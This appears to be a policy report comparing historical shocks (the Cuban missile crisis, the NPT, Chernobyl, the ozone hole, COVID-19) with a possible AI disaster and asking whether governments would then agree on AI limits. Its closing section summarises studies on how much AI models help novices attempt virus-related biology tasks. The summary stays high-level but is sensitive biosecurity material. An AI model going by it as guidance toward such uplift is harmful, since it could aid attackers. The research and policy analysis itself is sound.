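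The United States kept pursuing nuclear sharing with its allies after the Cuban missile crisis. In November 1962, Secretary of State Dean Rusk recommended approaching the Soviets again about a non-proliferation treaty, but wanted to reserve the right to create NATO's proposed Multilateral Force. In December, Kennedy agreed at Nassau to supply Britain with the Polaris missiles that became the basis of its nuclear force. He then authorised a similar offer to France, reversing years of refusal to help the French programme, but President de Gaulle turned it down. In July 1963, as Averell Harriman prepared to negotiate in Moscow, Kennedy told him to avoid any clause that would stop the United States from giving weapons to France.

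In June 1964, 20 months after the crisis, Rusk asked colleagues whether the government had looked seriously at giving India nuclear weapons if China obtained them. He would not have asked that if the government had concluded from the crisis that no other country must ever have the bomb.

Some evidence points the other way. Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* reports that William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said in 1964 that Kennedy had been willing to sacrifice the MLF. However, Foster was talking about Kennedy's determination to stop China's nuclear programme. If his recollection is accurate, it suggests that Kennedy might have moved sooner than the official papers imply, and that China would have been the reason.

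### China's test and the fear of falling dominoes

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. According to Miller, this was the event that changed American policy, even though it surprised few people in Washington and, as far as anyone knew, killed nobody.

The argument starts from American self-interest. An enemy with nuclear weapons was bad for the United States, but an ally with nuclear weapons had some advantages, because it could help deter the Soviet Union and would need less American protection. Stopping an ally could also damage the alliance. The United States therefore had reason to judge each country separately, and a universal rule was attractive only if American leaders believed that one new nuclear power would lead to several others. If an Indian bomb led to a Pakistani one, and that led to more in the Middle East, then helping India would eventually arm countries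 that the United States feared.

China's test strengthened that belief more than the earlier British and French tests had. China was the first nuclear power in Asia, so its neighbours had a new reason to want the bomb. It was also poor, which suggested that many other countries could afford the bomb too. An American intelligence estimate of June 1963 had predicted that India and Japan would probably not follow China. In August 1964, Foster's agency predicted that there would be ten and then possibly twenty nuclear states if the United States failed to act.

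After the test, Johnson asked Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to lead a committee on nuclear proliferation. According to Miller, it considered everything from letting selected countries have the bomb to making non-proliferation the highest aim of American foreign policy. Gilpatric concluded early on that exceptions would defeat the purpose, and the committee recommended a much stronger effort to prevent proliferation, accepting substantial downsides and risks.

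Its recommendations went far beyond a non-proliferation treaty. Arms Control Wonk (2009) lists a complete ban on nuclear tests, an end to making nuclear material for weapons, a freeze on new missiles and bombers, and a 30% cut in those already deployed. The superpowers adopted the part that restrained other countries, but not the test ban or the cuts to their own forces. They did begin talks on limiting their arsenals soon after signing the NPT.

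Opinion in Washington did not change immediately after China's test. Rusk could still imagine circumstances in which Japan or India should have nuclear weapons, and other senior officials wanted an Asian version of the MLF. In December 1964, Johnson told officials to stop pressing allies for a binding agreement on the force. By August 1965, the MLF was becoming a non-issue and the superpowers could start presenting draft treaties, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). It adds that almost every European state opposed the MLF, so the plan might have collapsed even without China's test.

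Scheinman (2021) agrees that China's test caused alarm and moved the Johnson administration from nuclear sharing to a global treaty. But some of this shift came before the test, which weakens the explanation. Johnson restricted help to France's nuclear programme in April 1964, and Foster's agency made its case for a treaty in August. Officials were reacting to a bomb they expected. This is consistent with Miller, who counts anticipation as part of the effect, and it suggests that governments can respond to a danger before it arrives if they take the forecast seriously.

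### Why Moscow signed, and how much Cuba explains

China's test explains much less about Soviet policy. The Soviet Union had wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands well before 1964. In August 1962, two months before the missile crisis, the Soviet ambassador called Germany "the number one problem". In February 1963 he warned that if NATO shared its weapons, the Soviet Union would arm its own friends. Dane Swango, whose work Miller discusses, argues that the NPT was mainly a way to stop West Germany and India from getting nuclear weapons while appearing to treat every non-nuclear country alike.

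Another explanation, from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, is that each superpower at first saw some benefit in having nuclear-armed allies but later changed its mind. France became more independent of Washington, and China broke with Moscow. The superpowers learned that an ally with its own bomb no longer needed its patron, so they worked together to stop more allies from getting one. The arrangement depended on most other countries complying willingly, because coercing all of them would have taken too many resources. The historian Francis Gavin also emphasises the long American effort to keep nuclear weapons from friends as well as enemies. In *Blasts from the Past*, he argues that China's 1964 nuclear test looked far more terrifying at the time than any "rogue state" later did to the George W. Bush administration.

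Leopoldo Nuti, in a discussion published by the scholarly forum ISSF, thinks these accounts understate how much changed in the 1960s. Nuti gives more weight to Soviet worries about West Germany and to the Soviet Union's progress towards nuclear parity with the United States. Boudreaux's view that the NPT needed mutual vulnerability is similar. Parity came gradually, though, and not from a single crisis.

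The argument that the Cuban missile crisis led to the NPT rests on the climate in which the negotiators worked. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Negotiating the NPT, 50 Years On*, the crisis had shown the drafters how hard it was to manage a confrontation between just two nuclear powers. China's test then showed them that there would be more than two. This is plausible, and the hotline and the test ban probably made it easier for American and Soviet diplomats to work together. But there is no way to test whether the NPT would have come later, or not at all, without the crisis.

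The two years after the Cuban missile crisis, from October 1962 to October 1964, are about as good a test as history offers of whether a shock leads to a non-proliferation treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had just been through the worst nuclear scare of the Cold War and were already discussing a proposal, but they did not agree because they wanted different things in Germany. A treaty became possible when the United States gave up the Multilateral Force (MLF), and the fear of many more nuclear states seems to have contributed more to that than the memory of Cuba. The crisis explains most of the hotline, a good part of the test ban and the Latin American treaty, and rather little of the NPT.

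The NPT also required much less of the superpowers than the Baruch Plan would have. Neither had to destroy any weapons, and both benefited if other countries did not acquire them. An agreement to keep dangerous AI from terrorists or small states would appeal to the United States and China for similar reasons. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would require the leading powers to stop trying to build it too, which makes it closer to the Baruch Plan, which countries did not adopt even after Hiroshima.

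### The long negotiation after the shock

The NPT took nearly four years to negotiate after China's test, longer than a policy window is supposed to last. According to the National Security Archive, serious drafting began only in 1967. The superpowers presented identical drafts that August, but these had no agreed text on safeguards and no separate article on disarmament.

Inspections were particularly difficult to agree on. The United States considered safeguards essential. Western European countries already had their own inspectors, through the nuclear organisation EURATOM, and did not want the IAEA's as well. The Soviet Union first opposed safeguards, then insisted that they cover EURATOM's members, all of which belonged to NATO. Negotiators took about a year to settle this.

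West Germany wanted assurances that it could still use American nuclear weapons in a war if it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American officials answered that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit, and tried not to draw Soviet attention to the weapons aimed at the Soviet bloc. This ambiguity helped to get the treaty signed, but states were still arguing about it at the 2026 review conference, where several criticised the American nuclear weapons stationed in allied countries.

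Countries without the bomb were largely responsible for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise to negotiate on disarmament. Burr (2018), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, traces the promise to their fear of being "frozen indefinitely into second class status". The superpowers accepted Mexico's proposals because they needed votes in the General Assembly, where 95 countries supported the treaty in June 1968.

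The NPT was weak at first, and Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. France, China, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa stayed out until the 1990s. The treaty was due to last only 25 years, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. An American official had also noticed, before anyone signed, that a state could legally acquire almost everything it needed for a bomb, withdraw and then build one.

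Even so, far fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than many people had feared. American intelligence warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build them. Since then only Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. People disagree about how much of this the treaty achieved. Etel Solingen, a political scientist, thinks leaders' concern for their political survival at home may have mattered more than international rules.

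### India in 1974 and Iraq in 1991

Two later shocks fit the theory better than Cuba does, because each exposed a particular gap and governments then tried to close it.

On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used heavy water from the United States, and India had promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it. The test showed that exporters who believed they were selling civil technology had been spreading the means to make a bomb.

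France and West Germany were also competing to sell sensitive nuclear plants abroad, and a country that imposed strict conditions would lose the sale to another. In 1975, seven suppliers began meeting privately in London, including the Soviet Union and France, which was still outside the NPT. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 it published guidelines that required safeguards on exports and restraint in selling the most sensitive technology.

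This was quick by the standards of nuclear diplomacy, partly because only a few countries had to agree. Each gave up less by showing restraint once its competitors accepted the same rules, and no parliament had to ratify the guidelines because they were not legally binding. That also made them easy to waive. In 2008, under American pressure, the group exempted India, whose test had led to the group's creation.

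Iraq exposed a gap in inspections. It had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, carried out partly at Tuwaitha itself. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were trying to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment.

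The inspectors had checked what Iraq declared, which did not include its weapons programme. In 1997, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement under which a state reports much more about its nuclear activities and gives inspectors access, at short notice, to places it has not declared as nuclear. It also lets them collect environmental samples, in which traces of uranium or plutonium may reveal secret work. The discovery of Iraq's programme had already prompted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten its rules in 1992, when its members agreed to control equipment that has both nuclear and other uses and to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities.

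The Additional Protocol still took six years, and although more than 140 countries have it in force, a state can refuse to sign it. The National Security Archive cites Iran as evidence that even the stronger inspections cannot easily stop a determined country from learning to make bomb material. An Iranian opposition group, rather than inspectors, exposed Iran's secret work in 2002, and IAEA inspections followed (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Sanctions and a 2015 agreement limited the programme for a time, but the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018.

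India's test in 1974 and the discovery in Iraq in 1991 revealed problems in an existing system, and neither was a catastrophe. Governments could respond through that system's inspectors, export officials and regular meetings. AI has no comparable international system yet, so a first AI disaster would be more like 1945 than 1974 or 1991. Governments would have to agree on an institution before they could improve it.

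### Nuclear arms control in 2026

As of 2026, recent nuclear dangers have led to few new agreements. Perry World House (2026) lists the war in Ukraine, China's nuclear build-up, the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites and a brief conflict in May 2025 in which India bombed targets deep inside Pakistan. Nuclear-armed countries have responded mainly by investing in deterrence. The United States is expanding its missile defences and France plans a larger arsenal. None of these events was a shock on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis, but the response to them is further evidence that fear of nuclear war can lead to more weapons.

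New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections never resumed after both sides paused them during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia refused to restart them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine.

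In September 2025, President Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. The US administration wants a new treaty that also covers Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China replied that the US and Russia should cut their larger arsenals first. China does not want to stop building while it is behind, which was also the Soviet Union's position on the Baruch Plan.

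The NPT's review conference failed in May 2026 for reasons that had little to do with most of the treaty's members. The final draft said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on this sentence. Iran refused to accept it, and objected that an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its facilities had been removed. Russia had blocked agreement in 2022 over Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, and the United States had done so in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East.

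The five recognised nuclear powers cooperated only on removing specific disarmament commitments from the text. According to the United Nations, a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control was also dropped during the negotiations. The next review conference is in 2031.

Inspections in Iran have broken down too. Iran told the IAEA in November that it would not discuss resuming inspections while Trump was threatening more attacks, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. An agreement that relies on inspectors leaves few options when a member regards inspection as a risk to its security.

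One more hopeful event was the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks. The statement set no limits and no steps towards them. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls it useful but "woefully insufficient", because a similar dialogue that the three countries have held with Britain and France since 2010 has produced no tangible results on disarmament.

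ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests starting with something smaller, such as an agreement to notify one another before missile tests. The United States and Russia already do this. They also still run the round-the-clock communication centres they set up during the Cold War, which grew out of the 1963 hotline and have outlasted the treaty that limited the two countries' weapons. On 11 September 2001, American officials used their centre to assure the Kremlin that the US military alert was not aimed at Russia.

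## Other disasters: when agreements followed and when they did not

The AI executive whom Stuart Russell described did not expect governments to step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". Chernobyl quickly led to two treaties. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and governments adopted both treaties exactly five months later. One obliges a country to warn others if radioactive material from an accident may reach them. The other sets out how countries can ask for help and offer it. Neither restricts how anyone builds or runs a reactor.

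After other disasters, governments took many years to agree, settled for something voluntary or dealt with the problem at home. Researchers who compared several such cases with AI in mind concluded that a shock is most likely to lead to an international agreement if five conditions are already in place:

- An established institution has the expertise and standing to bring governments together and draft a text.
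- Attribution is clear, so governments agree on what caused the harm.
- The harm crosses borders and gives several countries a direct stake.
- Governments' political interests are aligned closely enough to overcome their usual rivalries.
- A technical or legal solution is available.

The table applies these conditions to seven cases. Some entries are matters of judgement, especially those on political alignment.

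| Shock | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned interests | Solution ready | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | IAEA | Yes | Almost none | No | No | Voluntary guidelines in 1984 and 1985 |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | UN Environment Programme | Not yet | A worldwide risk | Yes, by 1987 | Mostly | Binding limits after just over 2 years |
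| Chernobyl, 1986 | IAEA | Yes | Severe | Yes, on warnings and aid | Yes, on warnings and aid | Two conventions after 5 months, a third after 8 years |
| September 2001 attacks and the Khan network | UN Security Council | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Binding resolution in April 2004 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | IAEA | Yes | Slight | No | Yes | Voluntary plan after 6 months |
| Ghouta, 2013 | Chemical weapons inspectorate | Disputed | Almost none | Only under threat of force | Yes | Syria joined an existing treaty after 24 days |
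| COVID-19, 2020 | World Health Organization | Origin disputed | Worldwide | No | In part | Agreement adopted in 2025 but not yet open for signature |

### Three reactor accidents and one agency

In March 1979, a cooling failure and operator errors partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. The American regulator overhauled operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. Other countries mostly studied the American reports and revised their rules.

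Even so, the accident had more international effect than its reputation suggests. Tonhauser and Wetherall (2019) report that the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States jointly asked the IAEA to prepare a convention on nuclear safety and emergency assistance. Governments saw the value of a binding agreement but expected it to take a long time, so they had experts write advisory guidelines first.

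In May 1984, experts from 19 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met to decide when a country should warn its neighbours of a radioactive release. The resulting IAEA *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) said that a country should report any actual or potential release that might cross a border and matter for safety on the other side. The guidelines also called for contact points available day and night, and listed the facts to pass on, such as the time of the accident, the nature of the release and the weather.

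The Chernobyl accident happened less than two years after that meeting. Soviet officials told other countries nothing about it until 28 April, when workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected high radiation and Sweden demanded an explanation. Fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany. Moscow did not give a full account until late August.

The negotiators could now turn the guidelines into law. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) defines a reportable accident in almost the same words and asks for much the same information. It needed the consent of only three states to come into force, did so within five weeks, and now has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. It also requires little of its parties. They can choose whether to report accidents that do not threaten another country, and they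 can opt out of the procedures for settling disputes. Under the companion treaty, each state decides whether it can help and on what terms, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) credits Chernobyl with forcing through conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. The obstacle seems to have been milder than that. American and Soviet experts had already helped settle much of the content in the early 1980s, but their governments felt no urgency about making it binding until Chernobyl.

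Governments took much longer to agree on the safety of the plants themselves. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after the accident, and limited it to civil power plants on land. Every three years, members report on their own nuclear safety and comment on one another's reports. The drafters called it an "incentive convention" because it relies on a shared interest in safety instead of penalties. Tonhauser and Wetherall, who worked in the IAEA's legal office, think the reviews turned out better than sceptics had predicted. However, in its 2010 report, months before the Fukushima disaster, Japan assured other members that it was applying the convention properly.

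In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. It is the only accident besides Chernobyl rated at the top of the international severity scale. The IAEA already had detailed safety standards, but they were voluntary. Russia and Switzerland proposed making the standards and the agency's expert reviews compulsory. *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015) reports that China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In September, the IAEA's board approved a plan of voluntary steps instead, though several governments complained that the text had become too weak (Dahl, 2011, *IAEA States Adopt Nuclear Safety Action Plan*).

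Switzerland tried again in 2013 with an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that set specific safety targets. Few governments objected to applying these targets to new reactors. But the United States and others with older reactors said they would have to close plants that were impossible or too expensive to upgrade. Most European governments, which had for years made plant owners pay for upgrades, supported the amendment. Manufacturers also lobbied their governments, fearing that the rules would favour a competitor's design. In February 2015, the members concluded that they could not agree on the amendment and adopted a declaration of principles instead, according to the IAEA (2015).

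This history is close to a controlled comparison, because the agency, the industry and most of the governments stayed the same while the demands changed. Governments took five months to agree on a duty to warn other countries and eight years to agree on a duty to report on their own safety. They have never accepted a duty to meet specific standards. Fukushima did less harm abroad than Chernobyl, which may explain part of the difference, but governments also avoided binding standards after Chernobyl, when the harm abroad was severe.

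### The ozone hole and a limit that governments accepted

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. Chemical companies resisted regulation for a decade. In 1985, British scientists reported that a large hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Every country has since joined, and the world has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

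This case gives the most support to people who hope for an AI treaty, because governments agreed to a binding limit on a profitable product less than two and a half years after a shock, and the limit worked.

The UN Environment Programme had been running negotiations on protecting the ozone layer for years, and governments had signed a framework treaty in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, was working on substitutes and came to support international limits, since they would also apply to its competitors. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, helped persuade an administration that generally disliked regulation to support them.

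The protocol also gave countries reasons to join. Members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members agreed to set up a fund to help them with the costs. The limits were fairly modest at first, and members tightened them as the science and the substitutes improved.

The comparison with AI is weakest on substitutes. A refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant. Less capable AI could replace frontier models for many commercial purposes, but it could not give governments the military or economic lead they hope to get from the most capable systems.

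Governments also limited a profitable activity when they tightened bank regulation after the financial crisis of 2007–08. The Basel III rules require banks to hold more capital. The largest and most interconnected banks automatically face closer supervision and extra capital requirements once they pass a set score. China, the United States and most other major financial centres follow the rules. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that all the major economies were suffering bank failures at the same time, that regulators understood how the crisis was spreading, and that governments could work mainly through existing institutions such as central banks and finance ministries. Basel III is a set of common standards that regulators agreed on and each country wrote into its own rules, rather than a treaty. A similar approach to AI would avoid the difficulty of ratifying a treaty, but it would still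 require the United States and China to want the same rules.

### COVID-19 and the annex that nobody can finish

COVID-19 killed millions of people and spread to almost every country, so it easily met the condition of harm across borders. The World Health Organization (WHO) was also ready, with decades of experience and rules on reporting outbreaks that its members had strengthened after the SARS epidemic of 2003. Scientists shared genetic data and developed vaccines very quickly, but governments did much less well. Wealthy countries bought most of the early vaccine supply, and a programme meant to distribute doses fairly fell well short of its aims.

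In December 2021, nearly two years after the COVID-19 outbreak began, WHO's members agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding but has no power to enforce it, and the United States is not taking part.

The agreement does not bind anyone yet because governments put one of the hardest questions in a separate annex, which they must finish before they can sign and ratify the agreement (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). Under the system planned for the annex, a country that finds a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In return, it would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. The agreement will come into force only after 60 countries have ratified it.

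Negotiators were supposed to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing by May 2026, but they needed more time. Developed countries want researchers and companies to be able to use the genetic sequences anonymously. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that this would make it impossible to enforce users' obligations, and developing countries would have to hand over data with no guarantee of getting vaccines in return. In September, governments were still discussing which pathogens to include and which laboratories and databases would take part. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given how much was at stake. The annex was still unfinished in November, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment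 to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* gives May 2027 as the new target.

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 made cooperation harder. Chernobyl's fallout came from a known reactor, but governments still disagree about whether the pandemic began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident. The United States and China each had political reasons to prefer one answer. An AI disaster could easily cause a similar dispute, with each government blaming the other's companies.

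The unfinished annex also suggests that bargains like the one in the NPT, in which some countries accept obligations in return for access to technology, may be hard to negotiate. Developing countries saw what happened to vaccine supplies during the pandemic and now want guarantees. Countries without frontier AI would probably want guarantees too.

### Agreement by order and under threat

The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to binding rules without a new treaty. Within three weeks, the UN Security Council ordered every country to stop the financing of terrorism. In April 2004, it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to outlaw attempts by non-state groups to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Countries must also secure the materials for these weapons and control exports.

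The hijackers had used none of these weapons, but the attacks made people ask what terrorists might do with them. In February 2004, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to other countries. His network had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea, which showed how the technology could spread. President George W. Bush had proposed a resolution in September 2003, so the exposure of the network probably made agreement easier but did not start the process.

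The Security Council adopted the resolution unanimously, with Pakistan, then a member, voting in favour. The five permanent members gave up nothing from their own arsenals, and all of them feared terrorists with such weapons. The Council can also bind every UN member without ratification, which some governments resented because 15 countries were in effect writing laws for the rest. Enforcement is weak because countries report to a committee that has no inspectors.

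UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is probably the closest precedent for an agreement to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. The Council could pass a similar resolution after an AI-assisted attack, and quite quickly if the major powers agreed. It could not restrain the United States or China this way, because both have a veto.

Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 because of a threat of force, after shared interests had failed to bring it in. On 21 August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area near Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government, while Syria and Russia blamed the rebels. UN inspectors confirmed that someone had used sarin but had no mandate to identify who. President Obama threatened air strikes. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and on 14 September Syria submitted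 the papers to join the convention.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons entirely. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, can carry out routine inspections, investigate alleged attacks and oversee the destruction of stockpiles. By the summer of 2014, Syria had handed over the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared. But Wasil and colleagues recount that it used chemical weapons again, failed to comply with inspections and eventually lost some of its rights as a member.

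Syria was a weak country facing a superpower, and its ally Russia wanted to prevent American strikes. Even under this pressure, Syria complied only in part. A major power might be able to force a small country into an AI treaty in the same way, but nobody could safely try this with the United States or China.

### Exceptions to the five conditions

Ghouta is an exception to several of the conditions. The direct harm stayed inside Syria, governments disagreed about who was responsible, and the United States and Russia supported opposite sides in the war. The ozone hole is a partial exception. When governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, scientists were still flying research aircraft over Antarctica to find out what was causing the hole, which had not visibly hurt anyone. A clear cause and harm across borders seem to help, but governments can agree without them.

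Every case in the table had an established institution, including those that produced only voluntary measures, so having one is not enough to produce a binding agreement. Because no case lacked an institution, we can't learn from these cases whether one is necessary. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines suggests that it may not be, since governments finished it in about 14 months, outside the usual UN disarmament talks. However, the United States, Russia and China did not join, which would be a fatal weakness in a treaty on frontier AI.

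After Fukushima, an attempt to toughen safety rules failed even though the IAEA had already written the standards. Governments have also reached agreements without a disaster. They agreed to keep military bases out of Antarctica in 1959 and nuclear weapons out of orbit in 1967, but in both cases they gave up something that hardly anyone had begun to use. It may already be too late to reach an agreement that early for AI.

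Political alignment matches the outcomes best, but partly because people usually judge alignment after they know the outcome. We infer that interests were aligned over the ozone layer from the agreement governments reached, and that they were not aligned after Fukushima from the lack of one. Yet in early 1985, an observer could reasonably have expected the Reagan administration to oppose limits on CFCs. To predict what would follow an AI disaster, we would need to measure alignment beforehand, for example by asking what each major power would have to give up under an agreement.

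Wilkinson and colleagues propose a different list. They think the response depends on whether people see an event as a shared crisis or an isolated failure, whether someone has the legitimate authority to act quickly, whether usable procedures already exist, and whether the main players have an incentive to make the changes last. This list fits Ghouta and the ozone hole better, because it does not require a clear cause or physical harm abroad. But it has the same problem with hindsight, because nobody can be sure that an AI accident will look like a shared crisis until governments have started to react.

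### Few cases, and famous ones

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions. Even if each condition is only present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. The conditions also affect one another. For example, a strong institution can investigate the cause and prepare a solution.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. People remember Chernobyl and the ozone hole partly for the agreements that followed, so looking at remembered disasters makes agreements seem more likely than they are. Suppose five of 50 shocks, or 10%, led to a binding agreement. If historians remember all five but only nine of the other 45, they will find agreements in five of 14 cases, or about 36%. These numbers are invented, and we do not know how large the real error is because nobody has counted the shocks that led to nothing.

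The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in the autumn of 2001 did not persuade the American government to accept inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has no inspectors, and negotiators had spent years on a protocol to strengthen it. The United States had rejected their draft that July, partly because it worried about exposing companies' proprietary information. In December, after the attacks, it proposed ending the negotiations altogether. The American government was willing to impose duties on others, as it did when the Security Council acted quickly on terrorist financing that same autumn, but it would not let inspectors into its own laboratories and companies.

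### Why warnings are easier to agree on than limits

Governments have repeatedly responded to a crisis by agreeing to share information. The superpowers set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and Chernobyl led to a duty to report nuclear accidents. After China was slow to report SARS, WHO's members agreed in 2005 to notify the organisation within 24 hours of identifying a possible international health emergency.

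A duty like this places very little burden on a country as long as nothing goes wrong, and the country benefits from everyone else's warnings. It does not have to close a reactor or let a rival catch up. A limit on a prized capability is a constant burden, and it is heaviest for the countries that are best at using that capability. Governments accepted such a limit on CFCs because substitutes were being developed. Older reactors had no cheap fix, and the United States refused to accept a limit on them.

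A duty to report serious AI incidents is therefore a much more likely result of an AI disaster than a cap on training. That duty would be harder to enforce than the one for nuclear accidents. Sweden discovered Chernobyl because radiation set off alarms at one of its own plants, so the Soviet Union could not keep the accident secret for long. If a company lost control of a model and regained it before anyone outside noticed, neighbouring countries would have no physical trace like radiation to detect.

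An AI treaty that starts with only reporting requirements might not gain limits later. Nuclear safety agreements started with warnings and reports, and governments did not add binding standards even after Fukushima, which came 25 years after Chernobyl and was the second disaster of the highest severity. The Montreal Protocol did grow stricter, but it contained limits from the beginning, and stricter ones became affordable as substitutes improved.

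## Scenario analysis: a biological attack made with AI help

A biological attack looks like the AI disaster most likely to unite governments, because a contagious disease crosses borders, frightens people everywhere and poses a common threat to rival powers. No known attack has depended on AI, so the evidence comes from experiments on how much AI models help an attacker, companies' records of misuse, and older attacks and outbreaks.

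### How much AI models help

"Uplift" is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the internet alone. The largest public laboratory trial found rather little of it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models of mid-2025, with some safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance.

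Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) finished the core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). But those with models tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, though it probably rules out a very large one from those models.

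Models help much more with work that needs only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than novices using them. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22% on a test of 322 laboratory troubleshooting questions, novices with models averaged 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%.

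*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that a lack of practical laboratory skill explains only part of the gap. The paper re-examined the chat transcripts and notebooks from one task in the trial. The task began with a choice that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate among those 29 was 41%, about twice the rate that the original count implied.

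Those 29 may have been more skilled than the rest, so 41% is an upper estimate. But the models in the trial often gave wrong advice, and models released in 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence about current models. AI agents matched or beat human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of practical molecular biology that includes programming a laboratory robot.

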